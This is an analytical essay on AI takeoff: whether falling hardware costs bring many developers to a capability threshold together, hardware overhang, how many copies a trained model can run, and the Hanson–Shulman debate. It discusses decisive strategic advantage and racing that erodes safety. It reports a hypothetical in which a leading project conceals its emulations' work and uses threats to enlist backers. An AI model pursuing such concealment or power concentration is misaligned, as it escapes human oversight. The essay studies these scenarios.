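# Hardware cost and AI takeoff: would cheap computing bring many teams to the same capability together?

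## The argument and the counterargument

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. One old dispute about takeoff concerns the price of computing power. Some hold that advanced AI costs so much to build that only the richest projects can reach it, so takeoff can't happen until their budgets are large enough. Others answer that computing gets cheaper for everyone. Once one team can afford a given level of AI, many more soon can too, so no team stays ahead alone. The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2008 about how far ahead a leading project could get, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They had to guess at most of the numbers, but data on chip prices and developers' spending now provide many of them.

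Both sides talk about reaching a capability threshold, a fixed level of ability that a system either has or lacks, such as being able to do all the work of an AI researcher. This is a simplification, since most abilities come by degrees, but without a threshold it is unclear what it would mean for one team to arrive before another.

### What an advanced model costs

Building an advanced model takes chips, electricity, data, algorithms and people. The model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. They are set in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of text and other data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the model's outputs. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing, and skilled people are needed to find them and to keep the chips synchronised.

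The term "frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time and the developers who make them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, broke down the development costs of four well-known models, including GPT-4. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total, research staff 29 to 49 per cent, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. The price of hardware therefore affects roughly half the cost of development.

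Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The count stays the same whichever chips do the work and whatever they cost that year, which makes it a good measure of how much computing a model took. The largest known run as of mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures. Who can pay is a question about dollars, though, so the operations need a price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

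cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second needs roughly 112 million chip-hours, which would take a cluster of 50,000 chips about three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu consider 15 to 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour plausible, and across those ranges the same run costs between $120 million and $560 million. Estimates of what a threshold will cost are at least that uncertain.

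They also depend on what one counts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost about $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity. A project that can rent chips instead of buying them would pay closer to the smaller sum, though rental prices come out about twice as high on average. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only a tenth of that went on the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest went on finding out what works. A second team that already knows what works could skip part of that search and reach the same threshold for less than the first team spent.

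### The hardware-cost argument

Set out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows.

1. Reaching a given capability threshold takes at least a certain amount of computing.
2. That amount costs more than all but a few projects can pay, and at the outset perhaps more than anyone can.
3. So takeoff waits until falling prices or growing budgets bring the amount within somebody's reach.
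4. The projects that can spend the most on computing therefore cross first.

The premise about cost has good support at the frontier. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster growth rate of 3.5-fold a year.

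Takeoff may not have to wait for computing to become cheap. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that buildout. Lenders put up the money against Anthropic's future payments, and two suppliers, Broadcom and Google, promised to absorb part of the losses on most of it if the payments stopped. The analysis concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing at the frontier, meaning that a leading developer can spend well ahead of its income. This weakens the claim that cost is holding the leaders back. But it does little for a project without such suppliers behind it, so the claim about who crosses the threshold first remains largely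 intact.

The argument also requires computing to be the last thing missing, a premise its short form leaves out. If the decisive ideas come last, the chips they need may already be in place (a hardware overhang), and the price of computing then explains much less.

### The counterargument

The reply accepts that a threshold has a price and that the biggest spenders meet it first. It adds that the price falls, and falls for everybody. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the idea a simple form. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware price-performance, f_h, turns the dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the operations into performance p:

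p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so a fixed level of performance needs a smaller investment each year and more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect.

The cost of training a program to a given level of performance can fall very sharply. Training one to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop by a factor of about 200. Pilz and colleagues also report that chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for this task every nine months. Over four years, chips would cut the cost by a factor of four and algorithms by a factor of about forty. The combined factor of about 160 is close to the observed drop. Most of the saving in this case came from better algorithms, not cheaper hardware. There is less evidence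 for language models. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

The price of a fixed level of AI capability falls over time, but the price of training a frontier model rises, because leading developers use the savings, and a great deal of extra money, to train larger models. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. When nobody has yet reached a threshold, growing budgets help the leader reach it, and falling costs then let everyone else do the same.

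Even if the price falls for everyone, many developers will cross the threshold close together only if two further assumptions hold. First, everyone must get the improvements at about the same time, which is doubtful when leading developers keep their algorithms secret. Second, many developers must have budgets not far below the leader's. If the second-largest budget is a thousandth of the largest, falling prices will still bring its owner to the threshold, but not soon after the leader.

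The same improvements that let a small developer reach an existing level of capability also let a large developer reach a higher one without spending more. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. In their illustration, a large investor reaches "Capability X" first, then a mid-sized company, then an individual. By the time the individual gets there, the large investor has moved well beyond X. Many teams may therefore reach the same capability without ever catching up with the leader.

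### Four questions

Much of the disagreement comes from running together questions that have separate answers:

- When does the first team cross the threshold?
- How soon does the second team cross it?
- How many teams cross within some given time, say two years?
- Does the order matter?

Suppose one developer reaches a given level of ability in January 2030, another reaches it in July of that year, and twenty in all have reached it by the end of 2031. The lag (the calendar time between two developers reaching the same level) is six months for the second developer, and the two-year count is twenty. These dates don't show whether the first developer gained anything lasting from its six-month lead.

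The hardware-cost argument is mainly about when the first team reaches the capability and which team it is. Even if the argument is entirely right, the runner-up could be six weeks behind or six years. The counterargument concerns the length of that lag and the number of teams that arrive together. Cheaper computing brings the leader's date forward along with everyone else's, so it does not close the gap by itself. The gap depends on how fast costs fall and how far apart the teams' budgets are. A short lag also does not mean that many teams arrive together, since two rival projects might reach the capability within weeks of each other and then have no company for years.

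Most people who care about this dispute want to know whether the order in which teams reach the capability matters, and neither argument, as it stands, addresses that.

### What "together" has to mean

As of mid-2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Whether teams four months apart count as reaching a capability together depends on how long the leader would need to turn its lead into something the others cannot undo. If the lag is short compared with that time, they reach it together in the sense that matters here.

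The extreme case of such an advantage is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the relevant chapter, defines this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Lesser cases might include permanent control of a vital industry. If takeoff lasts ten years, a team four months behind can still compete when the important decisions come up, but if it lasts six weeks, the leader finishes before that team begins. This is why Bostrom ties the size of a leader's advantage to the speed of takeoff.

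Others think making a lead permanent takes a long time, perhaps so long that almost any lag is short by comparison. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, points out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, because a small group with better tools still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. In *Emulations Go Foom*, a 2008 essay about software copies of human brains, Hanson expected enough information about progress to leak to keep leads small. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that other governments threaten war, or withhold components needed for making chips, until the leading country gives them access to its model. The time needed to make a lead permanent therefore depends partly on politics and can't be determined from computing costs alone.

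### Why the number of first movers matters

If order does matter, several teams close to building AI may be more dangerous than one team far ahead, because rivals have a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams, each with a capability between 0 and μ, all values being equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which turns out well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and μ is less than en, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en). With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams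 and 80 per cent for five.

Extra teams make the outcome safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of one half and μ = 5, the paper's formula gives a risk of 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. The model shows what rivalry does when there is a large prize for finishing first. Because it assumes that prize, it cannot be used to show that the order of finishing matters.

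The main argument for having several teams is that they limit the concentration of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a proposal to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A single project would make it easier to seize power, because it would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems to the public. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals may inspect each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. However, a single project would reduce racing within the West. It might also be easier to guard against theft, but it would be a more tempting target. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

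Replying to Hanson in 2008, Shulman argued that there are two ways to escape an unstable arms race over a winner-take-all technology: treaties backed by inspection, or trust in the motives of the leading developer. Hanson denied that the technology would be any more winner-take-all than others that undercut competitors on cost. If Shulman is right, a treaty has to bind every team near the threshold. Going from two parties to twenty raises the number of relationships to police from one to 190. As costs fall, teams that were too poor to matter when the treaty was signed also come within reach of the threshold.

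## Whether computing power or ideas arrive last

How many teams get near the threshold at the same time depends on whether they lack computing power or an idea. If they lack computing power, which teams get there depends on its price. If they lack an idea, suitable chips may be in data centres for years before anyone knows how to use them. In 2010 Shulman and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, worked out what each case would mean for the speed of takeoff. Their argument also has implications for the number of teams, though they weren't trying to estimate it.

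### Early and soft, or late and sharp

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with a forecast that several prominent AI researchers had made in some form. These researchers predicted that as hardware improved, processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades. Somebody would probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that, so such AI should exist before 2060.

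In a blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg discussed the weak point, the second step. ("Singularity" was then a common word for roughly what takeoff means here.) Having fast chips doesn't mean knowing how to build a mind. Better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software had often helped more. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg suspected a serial bottleneck, where each step has to wait for the one before. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand working for ten, because researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next.

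The argument also depends on how much an AI gains from extra hardware once it exists. Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the fast hardware available to it, because more hardware lets it think faster, think better or run in more copies.

Suppose researchers know how to build a human-level AI but lack a big enough computer. They will build it as soon as they can barely afford to, on the future equivalent of a top supercomputer or Google's servers. That will leave little capacity for more copies, so the AI workforce can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Takeoff will start at about the pace of Moore's law, the trend of regular doublings in what a chip can do.

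Now suppose ideas come last. Chips keep getting cheaper long after they are good enough for human-level AI. This creates a surplus of computing power, called the hardware overhang, so when the insight comes, the largest computers can immediately run a great many human-level AIs or a few very fast ones.

An optimist about software should therefore expect an early, gentle takeoff, while a pessimist should expect a late, sudden one. Sandberg found it hard to see a coherent case for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. He also thought a sudden takeoff would be more dangerous because societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AIs docile, and strong first-mover advantages would tempt developers to compromise on safety.

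### From speed to the number of teams

Sandberg's post mentions first movers without asking how many there would be, so what follows here is inference.

If computing power arrives last, every competent team already knows the method, and the order in which teams reach the capability depends on their budgets. If ideas arrive last, many organisations can already afford the hardware but lack the idea. One team reaches the capability if the discoverer keeps the idea secret, but dozens might if it appears in a paper or a few employees change jobs.

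Suppose a capability threshold takes $10 billion of computing when the richest developer can first afford it, but the missing idea is found ten years later. If the computing that a dollar buys grows by 49 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips since 2023, the price will have fallen by then to about $190 million, which far more organisations can afford. But a developer that still has $10 billion can buy 54 times as much computing as it could have ten years earlier, and run 54 times as many copies.

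Cheap hardware therefore lets more teams compete, but it also gives the first team to reach the threshold more computing power to use. This complicates the claim that falling prices bring everyone to the threshold together. The claim seems strongest when ideas arrive last and spread quickly, but takeoff is also fastest when ideas arrive last, so even teams that are only slightly behind may be unable to catch up.

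Finding ideas also takes a lot of hardware, as OpenAI's spending on research computing showed, so the two inputs are not fully separate. A developer short of chips can run fewer experiments. While experiments remain expensive, the richest teams have the best chance of both finding the missing idea and being able to pay for its use.

### A million copies on the first day

The 2010 argument treats the cost of running an AI as the thing that holds it back. Deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, has most of its cost at the start. During training a developer puts trillions of words through the model in a few months, while a single copy at work handles perhaps ten words a second. When training ends, the chips are still there. The number of copies they can run is:

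copies = training FLOP ÷ (seconds of training × FLOP per second for one copy)

A training run of 10^27 FLOP is plausible for 2026, since *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, puts the training compute of that year's largest models at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. If the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster performs about 1.2×10^20 operations per second. If one copy of the model needs 10^14 operations per second, the same cluster can run about 1.2 million copies.

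The number of copies the cluster can run depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If a copy needs 10^15 operations a second, a common guess for the human brain, the cluster can run only 120,000. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, a word or piece of a word. At ten tokens a second, which is close to the speed of human thought, the same cluster could run between 20 and 120 million copies. These copies would do less work than that many people, because GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, while the person gets through only about 30,000 in that time.

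Holden Karnofsky made similar calculations for different sets of chips in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, as did Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei in *The Adolescence of Technology* and a group of forecasters in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*.

| Estimate | Chips counted | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed figures above | One training cluster | 1.2 million |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million workers (range 400,000 to 300 million) |
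| Amodei | The resources used to train the model, about 2027 | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| AI 2027 | 6 per cent of a leading company's computing, end of 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed |
| Karnofsky | The computing used to train the first human-level AI, about 2036 | Several hundred million, for a year each |

Karnofsky's figure is so high because he assumes a far larger training run. At 10^14 operations per second each, 300 million copies working for a year would use about 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the training run assumed above. The more computing it takes to train the first human-level AI, the more copies its makers can start when they finish, unless the computing needed to run each copy rises just as fast.

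So half of the 2010 conclusion needs changing, because an early takeoff could be much sharper than Sandberg expected. Even if hardware is the last thing missing, the first AI arrives with an overhang, meaning more computing power than it needs to run. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point this out in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book on the dangers of AI.

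Since late 2024, however, developers have improved results by letting a model compute for longer on each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord traced the consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If each task takes a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or 12,000 instead of the 1.2 million above. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. That would give researchers time to study them, and governments time to see them, before they had much effect.

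The extra computing can also go into training, though. A developer can let a model think at length, then train a new model to produce the same answers quickly. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, repeatedly training its network to match the results of a slow search through possible moves. Where this works, the extra computing goes into training rather than into each answer, so the developer can again run many copies.

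Running costs also affect how many teams can use a finished model. Ord notes that a thief who steals an expensive-to-run model still has to pay to run it, and that an open-weight model is less attractive to users if it is expensive to run. A single leak or public release could give many groups the capability at once if copies are cheap to run, but would benefit only groups with plenty of chips if they are expensive.

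### Would an earlier AI already have used the chips?

In the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a forum discussion, one contributor doubted that an overhang would produce a sudden jump. They expected a slightly worse AI, with weaker algorithms or poorer data, to come before any AI that became powerful by exploiting spare hardware. The earlier AI would use the same hardware a little less well, so ability would climb in steps. Another participant replied that if the earlier AI came before the decisive insight, it couldn't use the spare hardware, and if it came after, its own arrival would be the sudden jump.

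Which of them is right depends on whether progress comes as many small improvements or a few large ones. The cost of classifying images fell year after year as algorithms improved, which supports the first contributor's view. But large steps do happen. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, describes a clear case in optical cables. Most new generations of cable needed one significant design change. The fourth needed three at once, so it came late and then improved quickly until it was back on the old trend.

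The first contributor's objection also applies to the million copies. The day before a developer crosses the threshold, its chips could already run a million copies of a model that falls just short. Replacing them with copies of the new model causes an abrupt change only if the last bit of ability makes a large difference to what they can do. If each AI is only slightly better than the last, a rival one step behind has a workforce that is nearly as capable, so several teams can stay close together.

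Yudkowsky and Soares think the last bit of progress may well matter, because intelligence probably has threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual, yet too quick for other animals to adapt to. They also argue that an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon make it possible to run a thousand much faster AIs. There is a lot of room to improve efficiency, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much energy as a large light bulb.

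The human brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb, which shows that efficient intelligence is possible but not how long an AI would take to achieve it. A comparison with evolution also doesn't show whether a team six months behind is too late. But the argument exposes a weakness in the early, soft scenario, because the size of an overhang depends on software. If a discovery cuts the computing power an AI needs by a factor of a thousand, chips that were just sufficient for one copy can run a thousand, even if factories make no new chips.

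### Do pauses build up an overhang?

The overhang argument later reappeared in debates about whether to pause AI development. The worry is that chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could suddenly train much larger models when it ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring this kind of overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. This overhang concerns the size of the next training run, whereas Shulman and Sandberg focused on how many copies could run.

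A commenter on the forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagines a three-year pause in which the chipmaker Nvidia releases three generations of processors, each four times better than the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing. If computing per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, it would increase 3.3 times in three years and take more than ten years to increase 64 times. Frontier training runs that kept growing fivefold a year would have become 125 times larger during the pause. With 3.3 times as much computing per dollar, a developer would need a budget about 38 times larger to return to that trend immediately. A sudden jump after a pause therefore depends more on whether investors keep the money ready than on better chips.

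Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good ones. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War interrupted attempts on the record, and engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. When somebody put one in a car, the record rose sharply for two years but did not quite regain its old trend. Heninger also looked at Prohibition in the United States, during which industrial methods improved a great deal. He could not find the cost data he wanted, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

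Heninger suggests some reasons for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and a ban drives away investors and skilled people. A ban can also slow progress in the input itself, and AI is one of the main markets for these chips.

These precedents are a weak guide if AI is unusually dependent on computing. Progress in most technologies depends on design work on the technology itself, which stops during a ban. A pause that covered only the training of larger models would still let companies sell their existing ones, and chipmakers would still have customers. The number of teams at the leading level would probably rise under such a pause (again an inference), because the leaders could not train larger models while falling hardware prices let others catch up.

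Some people have used this worry to argue for moving quickly. If the smartest AIs always need most of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough can suddenly fill the world with fast copies. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Building more hardware undermines the argument, because the next breakthrough could use the additional chips.

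### Scarce chips in 2025 and 2026

Judging by the chip market, the past two years look like the case in which hardware comes last. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. The hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Steve Newman notes in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that rents were rising even for a chip design four years old. Several frontier developers told the journalist Reed Albergotti, for *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026), that they worried they had not spent enough on computing.

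By contrast, Newman argues that there was an overhang in chip manufacturing capacity when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Manufacturers were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. This resembles the case where ideas come last, except that developers needed years to use up the surplus. A data centre can load a new model almost at once, but a factory has to switch products and its chips then have to be installed.

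The scarcity of chips in 2026 shows that they are valuable with the ideas developers already have, but not that more chips would be enough to reach a threshold such as doing all the work of an AI researcher. If that still requires an unknown idea, every chip installed before someone discovers it adds to the overhang, the computing power already available to use with the idea.

A developer can also use chips that aren't idle, by taking them away from paying customers or outbidding other users for them. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Many of the rest did jobs such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The stock of chips is also growing quickly. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* in October 2026 estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through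 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents built on efficient open models.

The present therefore fits neither of the 2010 cases exactly. Computing is expensive enough to favour the richest developers, as it would be if hardware came last, but the first developer to reach the capability could still put millions of copies to work. That number is growing faster than the supply of computing. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

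## The case for dozens of entrants, and the reply that the first can outrun them

In *Emulations Go Foom*, posted on 22 November 2008, Hanson tried to work out how many teams would race to build machine intelligence and how far apart they would finish. His example was brain emulation, in which a team scans a human brain in fine detail, builds a software model of what each small part does, and runs the model on a computer, where it should think and talk like the original person. This requires no theory of intelligence, and the owner can copy the emulation like any other program. Shulman replied the same day, and Yudkowsky and the economist James Miller joined the argument in the comments. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and much of the discussion.

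### A billion dollars for a 1 per cent chance

Hanson thought that exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less to run than most people earn would be worth many trillions of dollars, and he asked what investors would pay for a 1 per cent chance of building one. A project costing a trillion dollars might still be worthwhile for society as a whole. But investors would probably keep only a small part of the benefit, and nobody could convince a group with that much money that the project was feasible. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once the cost fell below a billion dollars.

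Hanson didn't give an exact figure for the prize, so suppose it is $5 trillion. A 1 per cent chance of winning is then worth $50 billion. A trillion-dollar project would lose almost all its money on average, while a billion-dollar project would return fifty times its cost. The break-even cost is $50 billion, far above the cost at which Hanson expected many entrants. At a billion dollars, an investor would still expect to break even with only a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, or with a 1 per cent chance if copycats took 98 per cent of the prize.

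The copycats matter because Hanson expected many leaks. Leaks keep followers close to the leader, but they also make going first less attractive. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical study from the same year, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) thought a firm unlikely to pay for emulation without solid prospects of owning what it developed. Hanson nonetheless expected so large a prize to tempt pioneers, even if copycats were likely to profit more.

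Even if dozens of teams try to reach a capability, few or none may succeed. If 36 groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 30 per cent, and the chance that two or more succeed is only 5 per cent. A close finish therefore depends on what other teams do after the first success.

Hanson expected most projects to fail within a decade, because few investors put up with losses for longer, and others would learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one project would produce a sane, cooperative emulation. The news would attract enormous investment, even if that emulation was very expensive to run. Rivals using a very different method would have to retool before they could copy the winner, but Hanson couldn't imagine many different methods. He therefore found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead,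 though he reached that figure by judgement rather than calculation.

The leader would still have to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expected the first few orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and the rest to be hard, with most gains coming from many small improvements. Some team would start selling once its running costs fell well below wages, even if selling risked more leaks. The first team with a working emulation might not be the first to sell one, and yet another team might be the first to make them very cheap. The winner's shareholders might gain trillions, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson did not see how this would lead to ruling the world.

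Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had shown the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing by 1968. The team deliberately used its tools to build better tools. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

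Hanson also argued that the best team's lead over the second best shrinks as the number of competitors grows. If each team's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two of n teams is 1/(n + 1), which is a third for two teams and about a twentieth for twenty. But this argument assumes that every team finishes with some kind of product, as in Hanson's examples of lawnmowers and phones, so it doesn't fit a field where each team has only a 1 per cent chance of success.

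### When the researchers are software

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman focused on the point when running an emulation becomes cheaper than hiring a skilled worker. Hanson had the leading team selling its emulations at about this point, but Shulman thought the team would do better to use them to make emulations more efficient. That work takes skilled engineers, and the team can now run copies of its own engineers for less than it would pay outsiders. A copy running at high speed can learn a new subject faster than the team could recruit someone who knows it, and the team can then duplicate that copy many times. From then on, hardware limits progress rather than the supply of experts.

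Shulman defined three quantities:

- s is the stock of knowledge, measured in standard researcher-years spent on improving the design.
- h is the amount of computing hardware the project holds.
- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The project has h × e researchers at work, and each adds one researcher-year of knowledge per year. Because knowledge makes emulations more efficient, e depends on s:

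ds/dt = h·e(s)

Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run and did not specify e(s), which left one commenter asking for an explanation in equations. The simplest choice is e = c·s, where c is a constant, so that every extra researcher-year raises efficiency by the same amount. Knowledge then grows exponentially, and its doubling time is:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (h·c)

Twice the hardware halves the time a project's knowledge takes to double. If a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 10,000 copies, h·c is 1 per year and knowledge doubles every 8.3 months. With twice the hardware it doubles every 4.2 months, and with ten times the hardware, every 25 days.

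Growth stays steady only if e rises exactly in proportion to s. If it rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time. For the same starting project:

| Efficiency rises with | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of s | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months |
| s | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
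| The square of s | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite knowledge after one year. Real growth would stop when there were no more efficiency gains to find. If the limit were a thousandfold improvement, roughly what Hanson's "several orders of magnitude" suggests, a project in the middle row would reach it in 6.9 years, or in about eight months with ten times the hardware.

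In the equation, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, whatever form e(s) takes. It can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth, because that depends only on the relation between knowledge and efficiency. The equation therefore doesn't support Shulman's claim that an order of magnitude more hardware would turn steady doubling into an immediate explosion.

The equation also shows how much Hanson's one-year lead would matter. Suppose a rival starts a year later from the same point, with the same hardware and no leaks. In the top row, the ratio of the leader's knowledge to the rival's shrinks over time, so the lead matters less and less. In the middle row, the leader keeps 2.7 times the rival's knowledge. With hardware for 100,000 copies each, that multiple would be about 22,000 if efficiency could rise that far. In the bottom row, the leader finishes before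 the rival begins. In the first two cases, a rival with more hardware can still catch up, and with twice the leader's hardware it draws level a year after it starts.

All this assumes that researcher-years simply add up, which Sandberg's later point about serial bottlenecks calls into doubt. It also leaves out the hardware that experiments need. It counts only the project's own research, as if the project and outsiders learned nothing from each other, an assumption Hanson disputed.

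### Where the hardware would come from

A state-backed project could receive a large share of the country's server farms. Shulman thought it could run many millions of emulations at once, because each copy would cost less than a skilled worker's wages. Human researchers, numbering only in the thousands, had been making good progress just before, so he expected this much larger workforce to improve emulations many times over, even with diminishing returns.

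Shulman thought a government that learned of a private project would seize it. If the firm running it somehow kept control, it could pay for hardware by selling books, music and games online without revealing that its emulations had made them. The emulation software would stay on the firm's own machines. The firm could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with server time to spare. It could prove its success by producing a long original text almost immediately, then use promises, arguments or even threats to get their help.

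Miller suggested that a group with $300 million could rent machines at off-peak times instead of buying them. If it needed them for only a thousand hours, Miller reckoned, it could use about $3 billion worth of hardware. That ratio looks reasonable today, since Cottier and colleagues' figures imply that buying GPT-4's hardware cost about ten times as much as renting it for the training run would have. But rivals can rent too, so cheap rental helps the first mover only while nobody else knows what to run.

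Miller imagined that the first emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. An emulation that slow wouldn't make a useful research workforce, but it would convince everyone that cheap ones were coming. Governments might then spend trillions of dollars on crash programmes, and the United States and China might each take large risks with safety to win. An early demonstration would therefore give rivals time to respond before Shulman's feedback loop starts, though those rivals may be states rather than Hanson's billion-dollar groups.

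### Opportunity cost, borrowing and secrets

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling a product for more than it costs makes a firm rich but doesn't make it better at finding new ways to get richer. Anyone with money can invest in research, not just the leader. Yudkowsky objected that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Hanson replied that this ignored opportunity cost, since a firm that uses its own product gives up what others would have paid for it.

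Suppose a copy costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $100. If the leader uses it for research, it gives up $100 an hour in rent. A rival that rents a copy also pays $100, so research costs both the same. Hanson added that if firms gained a great advantage by supplying themselves at cost, they would form large cooperatives to trade at wholesale prices. In practice, conglomerates usually work better as separate firms.

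This reasoning holds if rivals can rent the copies. But the leader can refuse to rent to them, and then they can't do the same research. The rent would also fall if the leader put millions of copies on the market. The last few thousand might earn little more than their running costs, so the leader would give up little income by using them for research.

Shulman mainly answered that only the leader would know the design, so each dollar it spent on research would achieve far more than a rival's. He also thought a profit-seeking firm had reason to wait before selling, because a sale might reveal the secret and competition would then reduce its returns. Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies sell services while keeping their source code private, so selling need not reveal the secret.

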